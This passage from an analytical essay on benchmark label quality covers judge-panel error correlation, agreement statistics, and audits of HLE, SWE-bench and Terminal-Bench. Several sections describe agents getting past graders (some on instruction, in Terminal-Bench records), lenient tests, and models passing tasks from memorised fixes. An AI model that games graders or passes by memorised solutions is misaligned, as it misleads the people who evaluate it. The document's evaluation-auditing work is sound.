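The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The models gave unanimous verdicts on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct.

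The size of this overlap can be expressed as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

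Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings, since a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was again worth only about two votes on a separate task, choosing the better of two responses.

Models also tend to accept whatever label is already there. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) used a council of three Gemini agents to look for products filed under the wrong category. With neutral instructions, the council's precision and recall were both zero. It started to find errors only after the agents were told to be sceptical.

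This makes it risky to skip human review when models agree unanimously, as Marro and colleagues do. Their narrow claims are probably easier to judge than Kohli's items, and individual models agreed with their human adjudicators 87–93% of the time. Still, having people check a random sample of the unanimous rulings would be wise.

### Measuring agreement

Builders usually support their labels by reporting how often the raters agreed. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same label, can be high by chance. If two raters each label 90% of items "error" at random, they will agree 82% of the time.

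Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater used the labels at their usual rates but independently of the other. Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. Alpha can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can treat "mild" against "moderate" as a smaller disagreement than "mild" against "severe". Kappa has the same scale as alpha, with 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb asks for an alpha of at least 0.667. *CleanPatrick*'s experts reached only 0.42 when judging whether images had wrong labels.

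Raw agreement and alpha can diverge widely, as they do in MDHJudgments, the dataset that Cecil and Freedman released in September 2026. Two medical experts judged the same 114 sections of text. Both reported an error in 90 sections, neither did in two, and they split on the other 22, so they agreed on 92 sections, or 81%.

The experts gave 228 labels, of which 202 were "error" and 26 were "no error". Two of these labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 202 × 26 / (228 × 227), or 20.3%. The experts differed 19.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.193/0.203, or about 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on only 67% of their 203 sections, but their alpha was higher, at about 0.15. They used "no error" more often, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. The difference in alpha may be noise, since the 95% interval for the experts' alpha runs from −0.12 to 0.27.

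Alpha can be near zero even when the experts were not guessing. When almost every item has the same label, the agreement expected by chance is so high that a few disagreements are enough to bring alpha near zero. In one of *TenetBench*'s checks, a single label made up 98.2% of the ratings, and kappa was 0.000 despite 94.9% raw agreement. If raters give every item the same label, kappa is undefined, as happened in one check for *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that resell access to language models.

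Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient with a lower estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates. For the 114 sections, it is about 0.76. A builder could honestly report 0.05 or 0.76 for the same judgements, so publishing the counts helps. In these counts, when one expert said "error", the other agreed 89% of the time, but when one said "no error", the other agreed only 15% of the time. A single expert's "no error" is therefore weak evidence that a section in this pool is sound.

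Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement between people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), models and people labeled the same 90 items. Two leading models from different companies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, while the two human annotators reached only 0.17. One of the annotators was not an expert, which may explain part of the gap, but no model agreed reliably with either annotator.

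### Medical experts against fact-checkers

The MDHJudgments study also compared two kinds of adjudicator on the same items. The items came from 541 answers by three chatbots, split at line breaks into 4,377 sections. For 140 of the answers, the researchers had told the chatbot to insert a factual error. After the first reading, 1,741 sections remained, each with at least two readers who all agreed that it made a claim.

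In 791 of the 834 sections that went to adjudication, the readers had disagreed or only the critic model, GPT-5, had reported an error. Another 35 came from answers with a deliberate error that nobody had reported, and in the remaining eight the readers had reported an error that the critic missed. Two groups recruited online, medical experts and fact-checkers, each judged all 834 sections. The experts relied on their training, and the fact-checkers had to find published evidence.

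The experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. Both groups mostly disagreed with the first readers by reporting errors the readers had missed. When Cecil and Freedman paired readers with experts and weighted each section equally, the expert reported an error that the reader had missed in 70% of the comparisons, and the reverse happened in 3%. For fact-checkers, the figures were 64% and 5%. The choice of pool exaggerates this pattern, because it includes 389 sections that only the critic, and none of the readers, had flagged.

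The two groups of adjudicators agreed in 73% of comparisons. In 18%, only the expert reported an error, and in 9%, only the fact-checker did. Cecil and Freedman suggest that experts may notice problems through their clinical training that published sources do not cover, or that the readers' comments may have influenced the experts more. The study can't separate these explanations.

The critic's score depended heavily on the choice of reference labels. The table gives the critic's precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two).

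| Reference labels | Sections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first readers only | 1,339 | 2% | 83% | 4% |
| First readers plus medical experts | 1,730 | 90% | 71% | 80% |
| First readers plus fact-checkers | 1,688 | 90% | 80% | 85% |

Scored against the first readers' labels alone, the critic looks useless, because almost every error it found counts as a false alarm. Its recall of 83% means little because it is based on only six errors, of which the critic found five. The five-point gap between the two adjudicated references is small by comparison. Both references favour this critic, because adjudicators reviewed its reports but not those of other detectors. When Cecil and Freedman reran GPT-5 with the same prompt and did not have the new reports reviewed, its median precision was 81–82%.

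The problem does not seem limited to this dataset. Cecil and Freedman ran the same critic on MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers with expert labels. Their adjudicators confirmed an error in 51 of 65 sections that MedExpert's labels implied were correct. But they used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's builders did, and some of the errors were minor or not really medical.

The choice of reference can matter much less for a ranking of systems. *PRISM* (2025), a study of searching financial documents, took its labels from the pair of experts who agreed most. It then rebuilt the labels in other ways, and the order of the systems remained similar (median rank correlation 0.972, minimum 0.812). However, its experts had all ranked the same documents, whereas the references in the table differ in whether anyone went back to look for missed errors.

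### Blinding and anchoring

Blinding means hiding information that can sway raters but has no bearing on the right label, such as the name of the model that wrote an answer. It also helps reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of blinding to build and check a benchmark of engineering problems, which they revised in 2026. Each problem comes from a template, a program that generates a question and a worked solution. Three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed 30 templates mixed with four that contained a planted defect. The experts knew that some templates had defects but not which ones, and they discussed a template only after all three had submitted a verdict.

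Before seeing the official solution, each expert had to solve one version of the problem by hand. Of 504 comparable answers, 459 matched the official one to within 1%, and experts rejected the item in 44 of the 45 mismatches. Every expert rejected all four planted defects. These were wrong numbers, such as a bad constant or unit conversion, so the result does not show that the experts would notice an ambiguous question.

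The team then had 15 experts label 300 model responses step by step, with codes in place of the models' names. Each expert later relabelled seven responses without seeing their earlier labels, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.828. Agreement between different experts was 0.781, measured with a version of kappa for several raters. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between experts came from individual experts labelling inconsistently. Blind adjudication then settled the 255 steps on which the experts had disagreed.

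Cecil and Freedman showed their adjudicators the comments of the first readers and the critic, because a comment can point out something an expert would miss. The medical experts first judged each section without the comments and reported an error 65% of the time. Reading the comments raised that rate by 20 percentage points. Eight of those points came from sections the experts had initially passed, and the rest from sections they had wanted to research.

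Some of this increase must come from useful information in the comments, and some may come from anchoring. The study counted a section as containing an error if the expert reported one either before or after reading the comments, so the comments could only raise the count. Mixing in a few plausible but false comments would have shown how easily the experts accepted bad objections.

### Labels that a model drafts

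Anchoring is a particular concern when a model drafts the labels and people check them. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make a 100-item test of difficult grading decisions. In *EHR-Bench*, the recruitment benchmark, a model screens the labels and experts make the final decision.

Suppose a model drafts yes-or-no labels for 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 60 of these and mistakenly change 18 of the 900 correct labels, so the finished set is 94.2% accurate. If the same model takes the test and repeats its draft answers, it gets credit for its 40 uncorrected mistakes and scores 92.2%. A different model that also makes 100 mistakes, but on other items, would score about 84.6%, even though both models are 90% accurate.

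Builders can check whether a model's drafts are anchoring annotators by having someone label a sample from scratch. *What the Middleman Delivers* has one author label by hand while another checks a model's drafts item by item, and it measures their agreement before they discuss the items. In the first batch, they agreed on 102 of the 103 answers that both had given a definite label. If the drafts had strongly anchored the second author, the two should have differed more often, unless the first author made the same mistakes as the model. In *EHR-Bench*, two annotators similarly judge whether a candidate fits a job from the public résumé and job description, without seeing the source label.

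### Dropping disputed items

Builders sometimes deal with disagreement by leaving the item out. For GPQA, Rein and colleagues had two specialists and three highly educated people from other fields try each science question. GPQA Diamond, the set on which NIST tested 22 models, contains the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the non-specialists got wrong.

Requiring both specialists to answer correctly makes errors in the answer key less likely, because two specialists are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer independently. It also removes some of the hardest questions. A question that a specialist gets right 90% of the time has an 81% chance of passing both specialists, while one that a specialist gets right 60% of the time has only a 36% chance. If the pool contained equal numbers of each, the harder kind would fall from 50% of the questions to 31%. GPQA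 Diamond is therefore relatively manageable for specialists, though hard for outsiders, and a high score on it is weaker evidence of ability on questions that specialists disagree on.

Other projects drop items for similar reasons. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* excluded an eye if its three graders each gave a different grade. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) kept only the labels its two labellers agreed on. Marro and colleagues drop every case that their adjudicators can't resolve.

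Cecil and Freedman also left a section out of a reference when that reference's adjudicators disagreed about it, which removed 22 sections from the expert version and 66 from the fact-checking version. But most sections had only one adjudicator of each kind, so some may have stayed in only because no second person judged them. If the same rates of disagreement held throughout the pool, a second adjudicator for every section would have removed about 160 sections from the expert version and 270 from the fact-checking version.

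### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of dropping a disputed item, builders can record the dispute. An "uncertain" label is suitable when the evidence needed to settle the question is missing but may turn up later. HLE-Verified, an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, keeps such a category alongside its verified and revised questions. Builders can leave the uncertain items out of the main score and publish them separately, so readers can see how many there are and what they have in common.

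A distribution of labels makes more sense than a single label when competent people have the same evidence and still disagree. For example, physicians may differ on whether "see a doctor if the cough lasts three weeks" is cautious enough, and further research may not settle it. If six out of ten call the advice inadequate, the builder can record that 60% judged it inadequate instead of labeling it "inadequate".

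The two kinds of label favour different predictions. Suppose one system gives a 95% probability that the advice is inadequate and another gives 60%. Against the single label "inadequate", the first system has the lower squared error, 0.0025 compared with 0.16. Averaged over the ten physicians' verdicts, the second has the lower error, 0.24 compared with 0.3625, because its prediction is closer to the share of physicians who judged the advice inadequate.

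Estimating the distribution of opinion takes many raters, however. If 60% of physicians hold a view, the share in a random group of three has a standard error of 28 percentage points. With 100 raters, the standard error is still about five points. Few projects can afford 100 raters for every item, but they could use that many for a sample of the disputed ones.

There are good reasons to insist on a single label. The chatbot either warns the man on warfarin or doesn't, and its developer needs a definite pass or fail. A split vote may also reflect inattention rather than real disagreement. If four out of five readers overlook a drug interaction, recording a 20% chance of an error would be a mistake. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* acknowledges that reasonable experts sometimes disagree, but still refers these cases to a larger group and takes a majority vote if that group can't agree.

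These are reasons to adjudicate before treating a disagreement as legitimate, but they don't justify discarding the votes afterwards. A builder who keeps the votes can still derive a single label and choose a different threshold for severe harms, such as failing any answer that three out of ten physicians consider dangerous. Users can do this only if they receive the votes as well as the final label. *What the Middleman Delivers* stores the labellers' original labels separately from the adjudicated ones, and *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* released all seven of its label sets.

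## Why items that models fail are often faulty

Faulty items are rare in most source pools but often common among the items that models fail, because models fail most of the faulty items and only a few of the sound ones. A builder who keeps only the items that models fail therefore keeps most of the pool's faulty items and discards most of its sound ones.

### How selection concentrates the faults

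Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let π be the share of the pool that is faulty, g the share of faulty items that models fail, and f the share of sound items that they fail. The share of faulty items among the failures is

πg / (πg + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 items (2%) are faulty, and models fail 18 of the faulty items (90%) and 49 of the 980 sound ones (5%). A hard set made from the failures would have 67 items, of which 18 (27%) would be faulty.

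A year later, better models fail only 1% of the sound items, or about ten. They still fail about 18 of the faulty ones, because greater ability doesn't help a model match a wrong answer key. The hard set shrinks to 28 items, and 65% of them are faulty. Unless someone reviews the items, the faulty share of a hard set rises as the models used to select it improve.

The table extends the example and adds a review that finds and removes 80% of the faulty items.

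| Failure rate on sound items | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Share faulty without review | Share faulty after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 18 | 8% | 2% |
| 5% | 49 | 18 | 27% | 7% |
| 1% | 10 | 18 | 65% | 27% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 18 | 90% | 65% |

A review that catches four out of five faults is enough when models still fail many sound items. When models fail only 1% of sound items, the same review leaves a set in which more than a quarter of the items are faulty.

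Selecting only items that several models fail can raise the share of faulty items further. Suppose 2% of all items are faulty, and each of two models fails 90% of the faulty items and 5% of the sound ones. About 27% of the items that one model fails are then faulty. If both models fail 85% of the faulty items and 2% of the sound ones, about 46% of the items that both fail are faulty.

Faulty items also shrink the differences between models' scores. Two new models might score 30% and 50% on the sound items in a hard set. If 65% of the set is faulty and both models fail all the faulty items, they score about 11% and 18% on the whole set, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to seven.

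The 90% figure is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the type of fault. A model will seldom match an answer key that contains a wrong number, but it may pick the intended reading of an ambiguous question half the time. Still, the general pattern matches the platinum revision of SVAMP, where most apparent model errors came from flaws in the benchmark.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an intake system that tested each proposed question on several leading models. All the models had to fail a question with a short exact answer, but at most one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made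 about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

This rule doesn't distinguish hard questions from those with wrong answer keys. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and 90% of those got through, they would make up 1,260 of the 13,000 questions, or almost 10%. This could happen even with careful contributors, since a 2% error rate is good for specialists writing difficult questions in their own fields.

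Expert review was supposed to catch such mistakes, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. A specialist may well need longer than that to check the answer to a question that every leading model gets wrong.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. The audit combined human review with AI-assisted literature searches. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when checked against published research. It also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

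The exam's makers replied with their own estimates of 15.4% for the public questions as a whole and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, with the highest estimate at 25%. Phan and colleagues call these figures rates of expert disagreement, not error rates. The distinction is fair, because an expert who rejects an answer may be wrong, and a published finding can be out of date. But even the lowest estimate is large for a test on which developers advertise gains of a few points. The makers also started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

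### What repairing the exam changed

In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then tried to check the whole exam. They divided each item into the question, the final answer and the worked solution, and judged each separately. Outside specialists reviewed the items, and several models attempted each one eight times to show where their answers differed from the key. Internal experts made the final decision and did not treat agreement among the models as proof that an answer was correct.

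If an item seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections that preserved what the question was meant to test. Models suggested further corrections, and an internal expert chose or combined the proposals. The 2,500 items ended up in three groups:

- 668 that were sound as published
- 1,143 that the team repaired
- 689 that remained uncertain

More than 668 questions (27%) had correct answers, because some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions in subjects where correctness is harder to establish, such as the humanities, mostly went into the uncertain group of 689, so many of that group may be good questions that the team couldn't verify.

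A better measure is the share of questions with a repair that could change a score. Zhai and colleagues don't give this number for the text-only questions on which they tested models, but their results imply it. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed and 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam. If the gain came entirely from the repaired questions, they make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the exam. The same calculation for the other six models gives 24% to 29%.

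All seven models scored higher after the repairs, by 7.8 to 11.5 points. The paper's abstract gives the range as 7–10. The models' order did not change, although some gaps narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. So the original exam could still rank these models, but it understated the ability of all seven.

Before the repairs, the models got 8–20% of the questions in the repaired group right, so g, their failure rate on these questions, was between 80% and 92%. About a third of GPT-5.2's failures were on these questions. But a model that fails a faulty question may also fail a correct version of it. GPT-5.2 still got nearly half of the repaired questions wrong, so the repairs removed only about 15% of its failures.

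The models also did better on the repaired questions than on the rest of the exam. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the repaired questions and, by the same calculation, about 40% on the others. Grok 4.1 scored 43% and about 24%, respectively.

One explanation is that many of the repaired questions were never very hard. One asks which part of the brain is damaged in a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The answer key originally gave the reticular formation and was corrected to the midbrain, where the nerve begins. A model that knows basic neuroanatomy would have been marked wrong under the original key, so an ordinary question could pass a filter designed to let in only very difficult ones.

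Two other explanations are less flattering. Models helped draft the repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. The rest of the exam also includes the uncertain questions, and faults in those would lower its scores. The published results can't separate the three explanations, so some of the gain may come from how the team made the repairs.

### HLE-Diamond and rising scores

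The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now uses it in its overall index of model ability. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes HLE-Diamond as 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, with a model checking whether each answer matches the key. In October 2026 the company reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

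Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the original exam in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking in August 2026, at 55.5%. The difference between 55.5% and 68% does not measure the effect of removing faults, because the models and the mix of questions both differ.

Faulty questions matter far more now than when the original exam was released, because scores have risen so much. For a rough estimate, suppose that the 15.4% of questions on which experts disagreed with the answer key are all faulty, and that models fail 80% of them, as the strongest models did in the HLE-Verified tests. Every model would then lose 12.3 percentage points on faulty questions.

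| Best score | Share of all questions failed | Share of failures that are on faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, early 2025 | 92% | 13% |
| 55.5%, August 2026 | 44.5% | 28% |
| 74.2%, November 2026, with tools | 25.8% | 48% |

The last score is Claude Fable 5.2's, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The estimate is crude, because some of the disagreements are probably not faults, and search tools may help a model answer an ambiguous question. But it shows why a fault rate that hardly mattered in early 2025 could account for about half of the best model's failures less than two years later. In September 2026, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, wrote about the original exam's "noise ceiling", the highest score a perfect system could reach given the faults. Under the table's assumptions, that ceiling would be about 88%.

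### SWE-bench Verified

Faults in coding benchmarks are usually in the tests that grade the code. SWE-bench uses problems that programmers reported and fixed in public software projects. An agent gets the problem description and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The programmers who wrote the original fix also wrote most of these tests to check their own solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

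In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score on this set had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults:

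- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the implementation that the description did not require.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of other problems.

In one task, an agent had to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that it recognised type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer had added but the task description didn't mention. An agent could solve the problem completely and still fail because it had chosen another name or hadn't written a separate function. Another task described one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

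The 59.4% is the fault rate among the 138 audited tasks, which were the ones a strong model had trouble with. By Bayes' rule, faults should be much more common there than in the other 362 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks (59.4% of 138), so at least 16.4% of all 500 tasks are faulty. An agent that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

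The other 362 tasks probably contain a few more faults, though not many of the same kind. Since o3 solved those tasks consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution that a model can produce. The tests could still accept incorrect solutions, or o3 could have memorized details missing from the description.

Many faults survived a review by three engineers. An engineer who reads a task alongside the original fix may not think of other ways to solve it. Strong models later wrote many of these alternative solutions, so the reviewers in the 2026 audit could examine working code that the tests had rejected.

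### Memorised solutions

OpenAI also found that a model can pass a faulty task if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a parameter with this name had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which it had evidently learned from public release notes.

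To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task, with GPT-5 adapting its approach over 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini gave details of both when given only the task's identifier.

Memorisation makes it harder to find faulty items by looking at which items models fail. Suppose that, in the pool of 1,000 items with 20 faulty ones, models have memorised enough answers to fail only 50% of the faulty items instead of 90%. If they fail 1% of the sound items, the share of faulty items in the hard set falls from 65% to 51%. The hard set looks cleaner, but the pool still has 20 faulty items, and the filter now misses ten of them instead of two.

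A faulty item can also distort a comparison between models. If every model fails an item because its answer key is wrong, all their scores fall equally, but a hidden requirement favors any model that has seen the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of this advantage and the faulty tests. Auditors have reason to investigate a pass on a task that engineers consider nearly impossible, as well as a failure on an easy one.

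### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. By the time OpenAI reported a second audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

This time, an automatic filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for every task and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and studying the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks,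 or 34.1%.

Agents had to investigate partly because a description that seems vague by itself can be clear to anyone who looks at how the rest of the project names its functions. A reviewer who reads only the description might call such a task broken when a competent programmer could work out what to do.

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same review. It could also be lower if the reviewers were too strict. The two reviews' counts differed by 49 tasks, which shows how much the estimate depends on the reviewers' strictness. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it sells models that the benchmark ranks, though its conclusion meant reversing a public recommendation.

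If 30% of the benchmark is broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. If the engineers were right about the 249 tasks, only 65.9% of the benchmark is sound. Even if the model solved every sound task, it needed another 14.4 points from broken ones, so it passed at least 42% of them. If the agents' count of 200 is right instead, it passed at least 28%.

So models can pass some "broken" tasks. In some of these, the tests cover too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. A model that passed all of those would still have to pass other broken tasks to reach 80.3%. The model that reached that score may have guessed what the hidden tests required or seen the original code.

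This also limits what anyone can infer from a score above the ceiling, the share of items that are sound. On an exam with wrong keys, such a score would suggest that the model had learned the wrong answers. On SWE-bench Pro, it could mean that the model was good at guessing, had memorised some fixes or had benefited from lenient tests.

### Tasks that no agent has solved

The strictest failure filter keeps only items that every model has failed on every attempt. These items are attractive because they leave the most room for progress, but by Bayes' rule they should also be especially likely to be faulty.

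Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined the production records of the benchmark's third version, which include 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. Of the scored tasks, 125 had no passes by any agent, not counting runs in which the researchers had asked the agent to get past the grader by any means.

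Each task has a reference solution by its author, which should pass the task's own tests. The researchers applied a series of checks to the 125 tasks and gave each task the first result that fitted:

1. If the reference solution failed, the task was broken. This applied to 14 tasks.
2. If at least half of the agents' failures came from the computing environment, such as a machine that didn't work properly, the failures said little about the agents. This applied to eight tasks.
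3. If there was firm evidence that a run could pass by getting around the grader, the task needed a new grader. This applied to four tasks.
4. If the records included at least one run of the reference solution and every such run had passed, the task became a "certified-unsolved candidate". This applied to 78 tasks.
5. The remaining 21 tasks had too little evidence that anyone could solve them.

Each task counts only toward the first result that fits, so the counts don't show how common each problem is. For example, a task with both a broken reference solution and a bad environment appears only among the 14.

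Two tasks with scores of 0% show why the checks are useful. On the first, agents failed all 33 attempts, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens (word fragments), but the reference solution passed, so the task may well be hard. On the second, all 18 attempts ended in an environment failure before the agent had done any substantial work, so the score doesn't show whether the task is hard.

Of the 125 tasks, 26 (21%) had an identified problem and another 21 (17%) were unresolved. The unresolved tasks are not necessarily faulty, since some may only need someone to run the reference solution and record the result.

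Lue Chee Lip and colleagues caution that the word "certified" overstates what their checks can establish. Of the 78 certified tasks, 53 have only a single successful run of the reference solution as evidence that a solution exists, and the other 25 have at least two. A second successful run makes it less likely that the first succeeded by chance, but it still tests the same solution.

More seriously, a passing reference solution doesn't show that the tests accept other correct solutions. The SWE-bench task that required `get_annotation` would pass this check, because the original fix used that name. To find such faults, someone has to write an independent solution or read the agents' failed attempts and check whether any should have passed. The certification also doesn't show that the agents failed at the difficult part, since they may have spent their time installing software and never reached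 it.

A panel of models made some of the judgements behind the labels. On 53 runs that were hard to classify, the panel was unanimous on 48, but its majority verdict matched the researchers' labels on only 41. The result seems less sensitive to the requirement that at least half of the failures come from the environment, since nearby thresholds changed the labels of only one to three tasks.

### Graders that reject correct answers

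Automatic graders for written answers can reject correct answers, just as overly strict software tests can reject correct code. A grader that compares text literally will reject "1/2" when the key is "0.5". Many benchmarks therefore use a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, as Artificial Analysis does for HLE-Diamond, but these models also make mistakes.

In an update to its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that more robust grading had raised scores slightly and left the ranking largely unchanged. In a test where agents handle banking requests, for example, the old grader had misjudged some runs in which an agent met a problem and recovered. The slight rise suggests that the old graders wrongly rejected outputs more often than they wrongly accepted them. But even a small error rate matters when a hard set is built from items that models fail, because a grader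 that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers adds about ten items to the failures for every 1,000 that a model gets right.

A builder can catch many of these faults before the items enter the set by having a person or a second automated grader compare each failed answer with the key. This is quicker than solving the question again. If the reference answer is "0.5" and the model wrote "one half", the reviewer can see that the answers agree without understanding the problem.

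### Graders that accept wrong answers

Selecting items that models fail concentrates overly strict graders in the hard set and filters out lenient ones, which pass answers they should reject.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 coding tasks have lenient tests, which miss most mistakes. A model gets 30% of the tasks wrong, including 6 of these 20 and 294 of the other 980. The tests catch all 294 but only one of the 6, so the model has 295 recorded failures. Lenient tests affect 2% of the tasks but only about 0.3% of the failures, so a team that reviews all 295 failures will see only one of the 20 faulty tasks and conclude that the problem hardly exists.

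The Terminal-Bench records contain evidence that items models fail are often faulty. They include the scored tasks that entered the benchmark and 555 proposals that its maintainers closed without accepting. Among the closed proposals that agents had attempted, the average honest pass rate varied with the main reason for rejection.

| Main reason for rejecting the task | Average honest pass rate |
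|---|---|
| Tests fitted too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instructions | 17% |
| Broken or unpredictable setup | 18% |
| A grader that agents could get around | 41% |
| Not difficult enough | 64% |

A reviewer who looked only at tasks with pass rates below 20% would find many of the ambiguous and broken ones. The reviewer would miss most tasks with graders that agents could get around, because their average pass rate is typical of a reasonable, moderately difficult task. A model assigned each task a single reason by reading the discussions, so the exact averages may be off. The gap between 17% and 41% is probably too large for a few misclassified tasks to explain.

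Builders can find lenient graders only by examining submissions that passed or by testing the grader directly. The simplest test is to submit an empty solution, which should always fail. The Terminal-Bench records include 1,309 such runs. They also include 4,668 runs in which agents were allowed to pass by any means, which can expose weaknesses that an empty solution would not. For written answers, a builder can submit plausible wrong answers and count how many the grader accepts. None of these tests proves that a grader is sound, since it may still accept a kind of wrong answer that nobody tested.

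Reading a random sample of passed answers is slower, but it can turn up mistakes the builder did not anticipate. This is especially worthwhile for high-stakes items. Suppose the health service's automatic grader passes any reply to the man on warfarin that warns him about bleeding. A chatbot that tells him to take ibuprofen and watch for bruises and bleeding would pass, and a reviewer who read only the failures would never see its answer.

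## What goes wrong when only disputed items are reviewed

Reviewers who check only the items where a model's answer differs from the reference label can find only the label errors that lower the model's score. If the model and the label share an error, the model gets credit for a wrong answer and the item is never reviewed. Several of the audits described so far took roughly this approach, checking the disagreements and correcting the label when the model was right.

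Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant analysis and were arguing about it in the 1990s. The same arithmetic applies to AI benchmarks.

### Re-testing infection samples

In the 1990s, laboratories usually evaluated new DNA-amplification tests for infections such as chlamydia by comparing them with cell culture, which means growing the organism from a patient's sample. Culture misses some infections, so when a new test correctly detected one of these, the comparison counted the result as a false positive.

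Laboratories therefore ran a third test on these samples. If it confirmed the infection, they reclassified the patient as infected and recalculated the new test's sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears). Some laboratories re-tested disagreements in both directions. If the new test and culture agreed, the laboratories assumed both were right.

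The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works through an example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In it, 220 people take both a new test and an old one. The last column shows the truth, which the evaluators would not normally know.

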